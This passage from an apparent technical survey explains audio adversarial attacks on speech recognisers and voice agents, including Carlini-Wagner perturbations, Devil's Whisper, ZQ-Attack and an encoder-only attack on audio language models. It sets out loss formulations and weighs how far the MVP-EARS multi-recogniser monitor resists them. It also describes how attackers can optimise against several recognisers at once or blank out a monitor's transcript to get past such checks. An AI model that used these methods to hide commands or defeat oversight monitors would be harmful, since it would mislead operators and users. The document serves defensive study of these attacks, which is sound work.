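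A burst of strange noise may still attract attention. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, instead changed an ordinary recording slightly so that a recogniser would transcribe it as any sentence they chose. They attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a neural network recogniser, with white-box access.

Let *x* be the recording, *δ* the perturbation, *t* the chosen sentence and *C* the recogniser's transcript. The attacker wants the quietest *δ* for which

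*C*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*.

It is hard to search for this directly because transcripts change in jumps. Most tiny changes to the audio leave the text exactly as it was, so they give no hint about which direction would help. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced the condition with a loss, a number that falls gradually as the chosen sentence becomes more probable:

minimise |*δ*|² + *c* · *ℓ*(*x* + *δ*, *t*), with *δ* no louder than a limit *τ*

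The first term is the energy of the perturbation, *ℓ* is the loss, and *c* is the weight on the loss. Once the search finds a perturbation that works, the attacker lowers *τ* and searches again, until there is no quieter solution to be found. Each step backpropagates the loss through the whole recogniser, so the method needs white-box access.

The loss has to cope with the fact that people speak at different speeds. DeepSpeech divides each second of audio into 50 slices. For every slice, it gives a probability to each letter, to the space and to a "blank" symbol. Software turns a string of symbols into text by merging repeats and then deleting blanks, so "c c a a blank t" becomes "cat". A blank between two identical letters keeps them apart, as in the double "l" of "hello". Many strings, called alignments, produce the same sentence, and the probability of the sentence is the sum over all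 of them:

Pr(*t*) = Σ<sub>*π*</sub> Π<sub>*i*</sub> *y<sub>i</sub>*(*π<sub>i</sub>*), and *ℓ* = −log Pr(*t*)

Here *π* runs over the alignments that reduce to *t*, and *y<sub>i</sub>*(*π<sub>i</sub>*) is the probability of the alignment's symbol in slice *i*. This is the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which developers also use to train recognisers of this type.

Suppose a recording has only two slices, and in each the recogniser gives "b" a probability of 0.8, "a" 0.1 and the blank 0.1. It writes "b", but the attacker wants "a". Three alignments produce "a": the letter twice, the letter then a blank, and a blank then the letter. Each has a probability of 0.01, so the total is 0.03 and the loss (with natural logarithms) is 3.5. If a perturbation swaps the probabilities of the two letters, the total for "a" rises to 0.80 and the loss drops to 0.22. A perturbation that only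 raises "a" from 0.1 to 0.2 leaves the transcript unchanged, but it lowers the loss, so the search continues in that direction.

### Results on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner measured loudness in decibels, comparing the highest peak of the perturbation with the highest peak of the recording:

dB<sub>*x*</sub>(*δ*) = 20 log₁₀(max |*δ*| / max |*x*|)

The result is negative if the perturbation is quieter than the recording. At −20 dB, the perturbation's peak is a tenth of the recording's, and at −40 dB it is a hundredth.

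Carlini and Wagner took 100 clips from Mozilla's Common Voice collection of spoken sentences and chose ten wrong transcripts for each. Every attempt produced the exact transcript they had chosen. The perturbation averaged −31 dB relative to the recording, which means its peak was about one thirty-fifth as high. They compared this to the difference between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking. The 95 percent interval ran from −45 dB to −15 dB. At −15 dB, the perturbation's peak is more than a sixth of the recording's, and a listener might well notice something.

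This measure is a rough guide to what people hear because it uses only the loudest instants. A hiss counts the same in a pause as it does under a loud vowel. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that the measure may not be perfect. They invited readers to listen to their examples but reported no listening test, so their evidence that people miss the command is weaker than the evidence in *Hidden Voice Commands*, although their perturbations are much subtler.

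The method also made DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as chosen sentences, with perturbations averaging −20 dB. Silence was the easiest output to produce, and a perturbation below −45 dB could make DeepSpeech transcribe nothing while somebody was speaking. An attacker with white-box access to a monitor's recogniser might use this to blank out its transcript. Comparing the transcript with the agent's action could still reveal the attack.

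### How easily the command disappeared

These perturbations were fitted closely to one exact processing chain. Carlini and Wagner found a quieter version, at −38 dB on average, that worked reliably only with the simplest way of reading text from the network's output. That method takes the most probable symbol in each slice. With the same recording and network but beam search, which weighs several candidate transcripts at once, the result was often closer to the chosen sentence than to the original but no longer matched the chosen sentence exactly.

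Adding random noise also removed the command, even when the noise was too faint to affect the transcripts of ordinary recordings. An attacker can compute a perturbation that works under many different samples of noise, but this made the perturbation about 10 dB louder. Making it survive MP3 compression required an increase of about 15 dB.

None of the recordings worked when played through the air, so Carlini and Wagner considered them a limited threat in practice. *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019) reports that a later attack, which hid commands in songs, did work over the air, though its developers had tested it only on music. Files uploaded to a voice agent avoid the problem because they aren't played through the air.

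### Nearly identical recognisers

Carlini and Wagner left open whether their perturbations would transfer to other recognisers. The largest early test appears in *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* (2020), a survey led by Hadi Abdullah. Abdullah's team trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting values. They selected 98 clips that every copy transcribed correctly, then used Carlini and Wagner's method to perturb them so that one copy transcribed them as commands such as "open the door" and "transfer money to my account".

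This gave 17,243 perturbed recordings that worked on the copy they were made for. None produced the command on any other copy, even among that copy's ten most probable transcripts. The team then tried copies trained with the same seed, and again nothing transferred. A second attack method, designed to make the first copy more confident in the false command, yielded about 240,000 recordings, and none of those transferred either. All these recordings derive from 98 clips, so they amount to far fewer than 240,000 independent tests, but it is still striking that not one worked on another copy.

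*SoK* attributes the failure to randomness in graphics processors, which can perform the same calculations in a slightly different order each time. The resulting small rounding differences grow during training, so two copies of a recogniser may end up equally accurate but draw the boundaries between transcripts in different places. A perturbation that just crosses a boundary in one copy can fall short of it in the other.

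The team also tried the easiest target, the sentence that the recogniser already ranked second most probable, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" in place of "Mary had a little lamb". These near misses transferred in 6.5 percent of cases when the perturbation was quiet and in 40 percent when it was louder. For the third most probable sentence, the figures were 3 and 31 percent. This could matter for a voice agent, because an attacker may only need to alter a genuine request slightly. Changing "pay Dan fifteen dollars" to "pay Dan fifty dollars" is probably much more likely to fool two recognisers than making a song transcribe as "open the door", though the team did not test payments.

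### What stops a command from transferring

Randomness in training can't be the whole explanation, because image classifiers have it too and perturbations transfer easily between them. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for the parts of a speech recogniser that limit transfer. They first removed parts of DeepSpeech, but transfer stayed at zero whatever they changed. So they built a recogniser for only the spoken digits one to nine, with about 250,000 adjustable numbers instead of tens of millions.

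They trained five copies in the same way. For each copy, they perturbed clips to produce every wrong digit and kept only the perturbed clips on which that copy was more than 99 percent confident. They then played these to the other four copies, which output the digit the attack was aiming for 42 percent of the time. Next they changed one feature of the design at a time, training five new copies and repeating the test for each change.

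| Change to the small recogniser | Commands that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Learned layers replace the hand-designed acoustic features | 60% |
| A convolutional layer replaces the recurrent network | 88% |
| One label for the whole clip replaces a letter for each slice | 99% |
| Images of handwritten digits replace the audio | 19% |
| Vocabulary of 30 words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Sequences of four digits instead of one | 4% |

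A recurrent network carries information from one slice to the next, so a mismatch early in a clip can affect everything after it. The hand-designed features smooth away fine detail, which seems to remove some of what the perturbation depends on. In the image row, the researchers flattened each image into a single line of numbers and fed it to a speech recogniser. The result does not contradict the same study's finding that perturbations transferred between ordinary image classifiers 100 percent of the time; it shows only that the type of input matters too.

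The type of output made the largest difference. When the model gave each clip a single label, nearly every perturbation transferred. A monitor that only marks each clip "attack" or "harmless" has this type of output, so an attacker who trains a similar classifier might find perturbations that also get past the monitor. Systems that identify speakers are also open to transferred attacks, and Abdullah and colleagues recommend adding a speech recogniser to check the words as well.

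These percentages come from small models and may not hold for full-sized ones. The group also trained large recognisers of a design called wav2letter, which has no recurrent network, and none of the perturbations transferred. So removing the recurrent network makes transfer easy in a small recogniser, but in a large one the long transcripts and large vocabulary seem to be enough to prevent it. Abdullah and colleagues expect this protection to last because a general-purpose recogniser needs both. But it may have weakened somewhat, because many current recognisers have replaced the recurrent network with a transformer and some have dropped the hand-designed features. Each change removes one of the obstacles in the table.

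### One exact sentence or any mistake

A targeted attack must make the recogniser transcribe the attacker's chosen sentence, whereas any transcription error counts as success for an untargeted one. Carlini and Wagner considered untargeted attacks of little use, since making a recogniser misspell "sentence" gains the attacker nothing. A hidden command requires a targeted attack, at least on the agent's recogniser.

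The difference becomes much larger with a second recogniser. Almost any disturbance can make it produce a wrong transcript, because there are so many possible ones, but the attacker needs one particular sentence, with every word right, from a model they never used. With the small recogniser, one word transferred 42 percent of the time. If each word in a four-word sequence transferred independently at that rate, the whole sequence would transfer about 3 percent of the time (0.42⁴), close to the measured 4 percent. For a 15-word sentence, the same rough calculation gives about two in a million. A short command such as "open the door" has better odds, but a real recogniser chooses from hundreds of thousands of words rather than the small recogniser's nine.

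Untargeted errors can spread readily from one recogniser to another. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations against wav2vec 2.0, a widely used speech model, and played them to HuBERT, a separate model of a similar design. HuBERT's word error rate rose from about 2 percent to an average of 11.3 percent. When they computed perturbations against HuBERT and played them to wav2vec 2.0, its error rate reached 8.4 percent. The same perturbations hardly affected a small version of Whisper, which stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4 percent. Xie and colleagues suggest three reasons: Whisper computes different acoustic features, it uses context to infer damaged words, and it can draw on clean audio on both sides of the disturbance. The gap between designs isn't always this wide, since the clips made on Whisper-small in *Beyond Waveform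 Robustness* also misled HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0.

An untargeted error in the monitor's transcript helps the attacker little if the system compares that transcript with the agent's. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a recogniser transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late as a credit for volunteer subtitlers, followed by thanks for watching. If an agent had extracted "open the door" from that clip, the two transcripts would still differ.

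### How different the second recogniser has to be

The evidence supports only the claim that a separately trained recogniser will usually not transcribe the same command if the attacker computed the perturbation against the agent's recogniser alone. In the earlier formula, a monitor that compares transcripts would then have a low miss rate on the clips that fooled the agent. MVP-EARS depends on this disagreement between recognisers.

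Counting only exact matches slightly understates the danger. A language model could act on "open door" as readily as on "open the door", and a comparison that tolerates small differences might also accept the near match. The search through the ten most probable transcripts in *SoK* is reassuring on this point, but it covers only copies of DeepSpeech.

It matters that the two recognisers are trained separately. Many companies fine-tune a public recogniser, which means training it further on their own recordings. Nafez and colleagues computed perturbations on four public models and played them to fine-tuned versions in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The average word error rate rose from 16.4 to 92.6 percent. They studied only untargeted errors, so this doesn't prove that a chosen command would transfer, but a fine-tuned copy of the agent's recogniser is a poor choice of monitor.

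The same issue may explain the main early exception. The attack that hid commands in songs transferred from Kaldi, an open-source recogniser, to the commercial service iFlytek, but failed on DeepSpeech. *SoK* suspects that iFlytek was using a fine-tuned version of the same Kaldi model. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues instead that the robustness of the perturbation matters more than the similarity of the models. It says the song attack had been prepared to withstand random noise, whereas the DeepSpeech perturbations were fitted too closely to one model. Both explanations could be right. The louder perturbations in *SoK*'s near-miss test transferred far more often than the quiet ones, which suggests that an attacker can gain some transfer by accepting more audible noise.

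The age of the evidence is a further reason for caution. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) criticises most studies for still testing the same few older recognisers after the field had moved on to transformers and self-supervised training, in which a model first learns from recordings without transcripts. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) reports that targeted commands can transfer between recognisers trained in that way.

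The claim also assumes that the attacker ignores the monitor. Carlini and Wagner's objective has a loss term for only one recogniser, but an attacker who knows or guesses which recogniser the monitor uses can add a term for it and look for a perturbation that fools both recognisers. Devil's Whisper, an attack on commercial assistants, already used more than one model to prepare its sounds.

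## MVP-EARS: comparing several recognisers, and audio made to fool more than one

If a perturbation made for one recogniser usually fails on another, a sharp disagreement between two recognisers is evidence of an attack. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2018) presents a detector based on this idea. The detector, MVP-EARS, runs the agent's recogniser alongside up to three others and flags a clip when the transcripts differ too much. It caught nearly every attack in the paper's tests, but each of those attacks targeted a single recogniser, and later attackers prepared their sounds on several.

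### Independently written programs

Multiversion programming dates from 1977. Several teams write the same program from one specification without discussing it, and the programs run side by side on the same inputs while other software compares their results. If the teams' mistakes are unrelated, two programs will rarely go wrong at the same time, so a fault in one shows up as a disagreement. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe two systems that already worked this way. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two programs gave different results.

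Zeng and colleagues treat speech recognisers as programs of this kind. Mozilla, Google and Amazon each built their own recogniser for the same task of turning speech into text. A perturbation is then like an exploit for a flaw that only one program has. Some multiversion systems take a majority vote to decide which output is correct, but MVP-EARS only has to detect that the transcripts disagree.

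### From transcripts to a verdict

In these experiments, the target recogniser, which stood in for the agent's own, was DeepSpeech 0.1.0, the version Carlini and Wagner had attacked. The auxiliary recognisers were DeepSpeech 0.1.1, Google Cloud Speech and Amazon Transcribe. The recognisers all transcribe the clip at the same time. The software then converts each transcript into a code for how the words sound, so that "four" and "for" count as the same word, and scores each auxiliary transcript from 0 to 1 for similarity to the target's. A classifier trained on genuine and attack clips uses these scores to decide whether the clip is an attack.

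In one example from the study, the speaker said "I wish you wouldn't" and the attacker wanted "a sight for sore eyes".

| Recogniser | Transcript | Similarity to the target's transcript |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 0.1.0 (target) | A sight for sore eyes | |
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | I wish you live | 0.58 |
| Google Cloud Speech | I wish you wouldn't | 0.55 |
| Amazon Transcribe | I wish you wouldn't | 0.55 |

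The scores in the table are an illustration, calculated from the plain letters and spaces without the sound code. They use the measure that Zeng and colleagues chose, Jaro-Winkler similarity, which starts from

*J* = ⅓ (*m*/*a* + *m*/*b* + (*m* − *t*)/*m*).

Here *a* and *b* are the lengths of the two transcripts, *m* is the number of characters they share at roughly the same position, and *t* is half the number of shared characters that come in a different order. "I wish you wouldn't" has 18 characters without the apostrophe, and "a sight for sore eyes" has 21. They share eight, three of them out of order, so *J* is ⅓ (8/18 + 8/21 + 6.5/8), or about 0.55. The measure then adds a bonus if the transcripts begin with the same letters, which these don't. Two unrelated English sentences can easily score around 0.5 because they use the same common letters. When Zeng and colleagues used a cut-off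 instead of the classifier, they set it between 0.82 and 0.88, depending on the auxiliary recogniser.

This measure misses small changes to a genuine request. If a perturbation changes "pay Dan fifteen dollars" to "pay Dan fifty dollars" in the agent's transcript, and an auxiliary recogniser transcribes the request correctly, the two transcripts still have a similarity of 0.96, well above any of those cut-offs. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their method will probably fail when the false command resembles what the speaker said. They argue that it still removes much of the attacker's freedom, because attackers can no longer hide a command in just any recording. That restriction helps against commands hidden in songs.

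### What the 99.88 percent measures

Zeng and colleagues collected 2,400 attack clips that all fooled the target. Of these, 1,800 came from Carlini and Wagner's white-box method and 600 from a black-box method that could insert only two words. The 2,400 genuine clips came from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. The results below are averages over five rounds. In each round, they trained the classifier on four-fifths of the clips and tested it on the rest.

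| Auxiliary recognisers | Accuracy | Genuine clips flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | 99.56% | 0.38% | 0.50% |
| Google Cloud Speech | 98.92% | 1.71% | 0.46% |
| Amazon Transcribe | 99.71% | 0.25% | 0.34% |
| All three | 99.88% | 0.04% | 0.21% |

With all three auxiliaries, the system missed about five attacks and wrongly flagged one genuine clip. Adding recognisers reduced false alarms, even though each one is another chance for a disagreement. This is probably because the classifier considers all the scores together, so one odd transcript isn't enough to flag a clip.

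Even the other version of DeepSpeech worked well as an auxiliary, which fits Abdullah's finding that commands did not transfer between copies of that recogniser. But detection accuracy fell below 80 percent when the auxiliary was a Kaldi model that made many mistakes on ordinary speech. A poor recogniser may seldom repeat the false command, but it also garbles genuine requests, which can't be distinguished from attacks by comparing transcripts. The auxiliary therefore has to be accurate on ordinary speech as well as different from the agent's recogniser.

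The detector also worked on attacks it had not seen in training. With one auxiliary recogniser and a cut-off set on genuine speech alone, it caught at least 99.83 percent of the attack clips, with a false positive rate of 4 to 5 percent.

The 99.88 percent figure applies to an attacker who ignores the monitor, since both methods computed their perturbations against DeepSpeech 0.1.0 only. Zeng and colleagues also tried to make commands transfer between recognisers. They applied Carlini and Wagner's method to songs that already fooled Kaldi, hoping to fool both Kaldi and DeepSpeech, but the resulting clips fooled only DeepSpeech. They combined two attack methods in the same way to target both versions of DeepSpeech, and no clip fooled both. They also changed a single setting in Kaldi, and songs made for the original no longer worked. In both combined attempts, the second perturbation was computed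 without regard to whether the first survived, so a method that optimises for both recognisers together is a harder test of the monitor.

### Training on attacks that did not yet exist

Zeng and colleagues expected that someone would eventually make transferable clips, which fool more than one recogniser, and wanted to prepare the detector in advance. They had no such clips to train on, but the classifier takes only similarity scores as input, so they made up the scores that a transferable attack would produce.

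An ordinary attack gives three low scores, since no auxiliary agrees with the target. If an attack also fools DeepSpeech 0.1.1, that recogniser outputs the false command, and its score will be as high as for genuine speech. To simulate this attack, the researchers drew one score at random from their genuine clips and two from their attack clips. They made 2,400 sets of three scores this way for each of the six ways of fooling one or two of the three auxiliaries.

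The classifier needed this extra training. When trained only on ordinary attacks, it caught almost all simulated attacks that fooled one auxiliary, but only 30 to 65 percent of those that fooled two. A classifier trained on attacks that fooled Google and Amazon did even worse on those that fooled Google and DeepSpeech 0.1.1, catching just 10 percent. It presumably relied on DeepSpeech 0.1.1 to reveal an attack, but in these attacks that recogniser's transcript matched the target's.

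The final version was trained on all three ways of fooling two auxiliaries. It missed 2.08 percent of those attacks but caught every ordinary attack and every attack that fooled one auxiliary. Its false positive rate was 3.47 percent, up from 0.04 percent for the original. At 100,000 genuine requests a day, false alarms would rise from about 40 to about 3,470. The detector now has to treat disagreement from a single auxiliary as suspicious, and genuine speech sometimes causes such disagreement too.

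No amount of training can make the classifier detect an attack that fools every recogniser, because the attack's three scores would all be high, exactly as they are for a genuine request. The simulation also assumes that an attack fools an auxiliary recogniser either completely or not at all. A real clip might make an auxiliary transcribe half of the command, and the resulting scores could fall between the two groups.

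### Do separate versions fail separately?

Software engineers had already tested the assumption that MVP-EARS borrows. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities independently write the same program, a simplified missile-defence system that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on the same million random inputs. Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded more than 99 percent of the time.

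If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates suggest that two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. Some of the students had made the same subtle mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true once the computer rounds its numbers. Several forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, and handled only one of the cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to make the same errors.

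Supporters of multiversion programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They concluded that several versions can still be more reliable than one, but by less than a calculation that assumes independence would predict.

Knight and Leveson's result applies only partly to recognisers. Designers of different recognisers may share training data, published methods and even components, which would give their systems more in common than the students' programs had. However, Knight and Leveson counted any two failures on the same input, even if the wrong answers differed, whereas a hidden command has to produce nearly the same wrong sentence in both recognisers. They also used random inputs, while an attacker searches for inputs that make both systems fail.

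Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that failures are independent in software that must almost never fail. An audio monitor is easier to test, because even a miss rate of one in a hundred would be useful, and a few thousand attack clips are enough to measure it. Those clips need to come from someone trying to fool both the monitor and the agent.

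### Devil's Whisper: songs that commercial assistants obeyed

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Devil's Whisper*, hid commands in songs and played them to commercial assistants whose recognisers they could not inspect. They prepared the songs on two surrogate models. One was a large, open recogniser from the Kaldi project, unrelated to the targets. The other was a small recogniser they trained to imitate one company's system on a few commands.

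To train the small model, the researchers synthesised the commands in several voices, varied the speed and added noise. They sent about 1,500 of these clips to the company's online transcription service and kept the ones it transcribed correctly. They then adjusted each song using the large and small models in turn, testing some of the results on the online service. The large model supplied most of the general features of the command, and the small one fitted them to the target company's recogniser. Both models seem to have been necessary. When the group skipped the imitation step and alternated between two general recognisers, only one of four commands worked on Google Assistant and none worked on Google Home.

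The researchers tested Google Assistant, Google Home, Microsoft Cortana and Amazon Echo. IBM sold no assistant, so they played the songs through a loudspeaker, recorded them, and sent the recordings to IBM's transcription service. They tried ten commands on each.

| Product | Commands that worked | Average share of plays that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | 10 of 10 | 40% |
| Google Home | 9 of 10 | 69% |
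| Microsoft Cortana | 10 of 10 | 49% |
| Amazon Echo | 10 of 10 | 59% |
| IBM (recorded) | 10 of 10 | 53% |

The middle column gives the 98 percent success rate for which the study is known. A command counted as working if at least one song made the product obey it at least twice in up to 30 plays. The last column averages over the commands that worked, but results varied widely between them. An Echo responded to "what is the weather?" in all 30 plays and "open my door" in 17, while Google Assistant opened YouTube in only four. Most tests were done within half a metre, although one command worked on an Echo from two metres.

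The group also asked 70 online participants to listen to the songs. Nobody recognised more than half the words of a command on first hearing, and 1.4 percent did on the second. Two-thirds noticed noise, and another 16 percent thought somebody was talking in the background. When the researchers instead mixed plain spoken commands into the same songs, loud enough to work about as often as the hidden ones, participants recognised 43 percent of them the first time.

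### One clip and several recognisers

The Devil's Whisper study doesn't report playing one song to several products at the same time. The songs for Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's assistants began with different wake phrases, so a song made for Google Assistant would not normally have woken an Echo. The study came closest to testing one clip on two products when it used Apple's Siri. Apple offered no public transcription service to imitate, so the researchers removed the wake words from seven songs made for the other companies' assistants and played them to Siri while it was already listening. Siri recognised all seven commands.

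That is a small number of songs, but they transferred from one company's recogniser to another's without any adjustment, and MVP-EARS assumes such transfer is rare. The songs worked when tested in January 2019 but had stopped working by July. By then, seven of eight songs containing a plainly spoken command also failed, so Apple may simply have changed how Siri handles speech over music.

Other results from the same study support the idea of a second recogniser, since they show that even two from the same company can disagree about an attack. Songs prepared on the Kaldi model alone worked for all ten commands on Google's phone-call recogniser and for none on its voice-command recogniser. No one seems to have run MVP-EARS on the Devil's Whisper songs, so it is hard to say how many it would catch.

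A later attack poses a more serious problem for comparing recognisers. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, describe ZQ-Attack, which is designed to fool recognisers the attacker has never used. They chose surrogate models of different designs and adjusted the perturbation on each in turn, using information from the earlier ones so that progress on one model didn't undo progress on the others. They also checked the result against all the surrogates. The combined attacks by Zeng and colleagues lacked this joint optimisation.

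Fang and colleagues report success rates of 100 percent on four online transcription services, on 16 open-source recognisers and, through a loudspeaker, on two commercial voice assistants. They prepared the clips without sending anything to these systems. The perturbations had on average about 1/155 of the recording's energy for the online services and 1/38 for the assistants. If the same clip fools all 16 open-source recognisers, MVP-EARS could use every one of them as an auxiliary and still find no disagreement. The average loudness differed between the groups of targets, so the researchers may not have used the same clips for every group. Even so, a 100 percent success rate on so many systems leaves little reason to expect any of them to resist.

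Part of the explanation may be that ZQ-Attack first mixes a very quiet synthetic voice speaking the command into the recording, then adjusts the mixture. Carlini and Wagner started from the unchanged recording. Every recogniser therefore has some faint but real speech to pick up in ZQ-Attack's audio. In this respect the attack is more like an ultrasonic command than a perturbation fitted to one model. A detector that looks for a second, quieter voice might work better against it than comparing transcripts, but that would need testing.

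### Comparisons on current models

Recent work on this kind of detector seems scarce. Nobody seems to have published a test of MVP-EARS on the recognisers and audio language models that voice agents use now, so its accuracy on them is unknown.

The perturbations that Xie and colleagues computed on wav2vec 2.0 affected HuBERT much more than Whisper, so an operator whose agent uses wav2vec 2.0 would do better to check it with Whisper than with HuBERT. But these perturbations were meant to cause any error, not to produce a chosen command, and Xie and colleagues leave open whether perturbations computed on both designs at once could transfer between them. ZQ-Attack suggests that audio prepared on a mixture of designs can do so for chosen commands. Voice agents also commonly use Whisper themselves, and for those agents it is not a separate check.

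Comparing recognisers may not help against some attacks. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) tested 11 agents against attacks in which a third party speaks instructions over the user's own speech. These are real words, so a second recogniser may well transcribe them too. The study's defence, CADV, separates the overlapping voices and checks whether the instruction comes from the same speaker as the rest of the conversation. CADV sharply reduced the attacks' success. False alarms were low in most settings but rose when many people were talking, as they might in an office or at a family dinner.

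### What several recognisers cost

Running recognisers in parallel need not add much delay. DeepSpeech 0.1.0 took 8.8 seconds per clip on Zeng and colleagues' machine, and adding DeepSpeech 0.1.1 as a monitor increased this by 0.065 seconds. Comparing and classifying the transcripts took a few millionths of a second. The online services were slower, especially Amazon Transcribe. Zeng and colleagues recommend running all the recognisers locally, which avoids the network delay but requires enough computing power to run several at once.

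The monitor only has to finish before a tool call that could do harm, so the agent can start speaking before the check is done. This matters because a modern voice agent has to answer within a second or so, and even a short wait before every reply would annoy users. A user who has just asked for a bank transfer will probably tolerate another second, and a request for the weather doesn't need a second transcript.

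The larger problem is that recognisers can also disagree about genuine speech. The false positive rate of 0.04 percent comes from clean audiobook readings, but people talk to voice agents in noisy places such as kitchens and cars. In one experiment, Zeng and colleagues added noise with four times the energy of the speech to 118 ordinary clips. People could still understand the words, but more than 80 percent of the recogniser's output was wrong, and the detector flagged over 90 percent of the clips. The researchers count this as a success against attacks that only aim to cause errors. For a person giving an honest command next to a loud machine, it would be a false alarm, although the agent would probably have misunderstood the command anyway.

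The false alarms would also fall unevenly on users. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) found that the best-performing systems had average word error rates of 12 to 18 percent for Kenyan and Ugandan English, but two or three times as high for West and North African accents. *Connecting the Dots* (2026), which follows recognisers from DeepSpeech to current models, reports that the gap between standard and minority varieties of English has persisted. Two recognisers that each get a quarter of the words wrong will often get different words wrong. If the cut-off was chosen using recordings of American audiobook readers, a speaker from Lagos could have many more requests held up than one from Chicago. To find out, an operator has to measure the false positive rate separately for each group of users.

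Recognisers make the most errors on names and numbers, which are also what an attacker would most like to change. On the African recordings, most systems had error rates above 40 percent for names, numbers and spoken financial commands. *Beyond WER* (Husain, Pandey and Singh, 2026) studied conversational English from India, Indonesia and Latin America. One model recovered 53 to 55 percent of names and similar items before it was trained specially for these speakers, and 80 to 85 percent afterwards. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) found that every dictation system it tested got names wrong more often than other words, but much of the difference came from whispered messages and recordings with a fan running. On quiet English recordings, no system was clearly worse on names than on other words.

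*VoiceCodeBench* (2026) suggests how often good recognisers might disagree about such details. It tested 19 systems on items that have to be exactly right, and about one attempt in six failed. The two best systems recovered 91.8 and 91.6 percent of the items, so they could disagree on as many as 17 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because they are likely to fail on many of the same items. A low overall error rate was little help in choosing between systems, since the one with the lowest word error rate came twelfth on exact items.

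A strict comparison would therefore stop many legitimate payments to people with unusual names, while a loose one like MVP-EARS's misses a changed amount. One compromise is to compare the whole request loosely, check only the recipient and the amount strictly, and ask the user if the recognisers disagree on either.

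## Whisper and other shared encoders: when agent and monitor are built on the same part

Comparing recognisers helps only if they make different mistakes, and products from different companies can contain the same audio encoder. OpenAI released Whisper's code and weights under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, and training a comparable encoder takes a very large amount of recorded speech. If an attack takes effect inside an encoder that the agent and the monitor share, the monitor's transcript isn't really an independent check.

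An agent and its monitor can share an encoder to different degrees. They may use identical copies, or one developer may have trained its copy further. They may also use encoders of the same design that different teams trained separately. In the tests so far, hidden commands carried over much more readily between copies of one trained encoder than between encoders that shared only a design.

### Which models use which encoder

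Whisper's encoder feeds a decoder, which writes the transcript one piece at a time. A developer can keep the encoder and replace the decoder with a large language model. Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio is built this way, according to *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*. *SoundBreak* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) lists the encoders of three models that take video as well as sound. Chen and colleagues note that two sizes of Mistral's Voxtral have the same audio encoder but different language models.

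| Model | Audio encoder | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | its own | none (Whisper's decoder) |
| Qwen2-Audio | Whisper-large-v3 | 7 billion parameters |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | "Whisper-style" | Qwen2.5 |
| Qwen 3 Omni | "Whisper-style" | Qwen3 |
| Voxtral-Mini | same as Voxtral-Small | Ministral (3 billion parameters) |
| Voxtral-Small | same as Voxtral-Mini | Mistral-Small-3 (24 billion parameters) |
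| VideoLLaMA2 | BEATs | Qwen2-7B-Instruct |

"Whisper-style" could mean that the Qwen Omni models contain OpenAI's trained weights or only that they follow the same design. Companies that sell closed voice agents often don't say which encoder they use, so an operator may have to ask.

Suppose an operator runs an agent on Qwen2-Audio and checks it with Whisper-large-v3, a popular and accurate recogniser. Although the two products come from different companies, they may process the sound identically until Qwen's language model or Whisper's decoder takes over.

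### An attack that uses only the encoder

*Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, from December 2025, describes an attacker who has a copy of the encoder but knows nothing about the language model behind it. Most attacks on audio language models start from the words the attacker wants the model to output and work backwards through the whole system. This one, called U-TLSA, starts from a synthetic voice speaking the command. The researchers run that voice through the encoder and store the output, then look for a perturbation that makes the encoder produce nearly the same output for a completely different recording.

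The encoder outputs a list of numbers, a vector, for each short slice of sound. Let *b<sub>i</sub>* be the vector for slice *i* of the spoken command, and *a<sub>i</sub>* the vector for slice *i* of a harmless recording *x* with the perturbation *δ* added. For *n* slices, the attack minimises

(1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (1 − cos(*a<sub>i</sub>*, *b<sub>i</sub>*)),

averaged over many recordings *x*, with a limit on how loud *δ* can be. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. As an illustration with vectors of only two numbers, let the command's vector be (3, 4). If the harmless recording gives (−4, 3), the cosine is 0 and that slice contributes 1 to the total. If the perturbation shifts it to (4, 3), the cosine rises to 0.96 and the contribution drops to 0.04.

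The attack doesn't need the language model because the encoder's output is the model's only information about the sound. If the attack audio produced exactly the same output as the spoken command, any language model would receive the same input for both. In practice the match is only approximate, so whether the model still picks up the command has to be tested.

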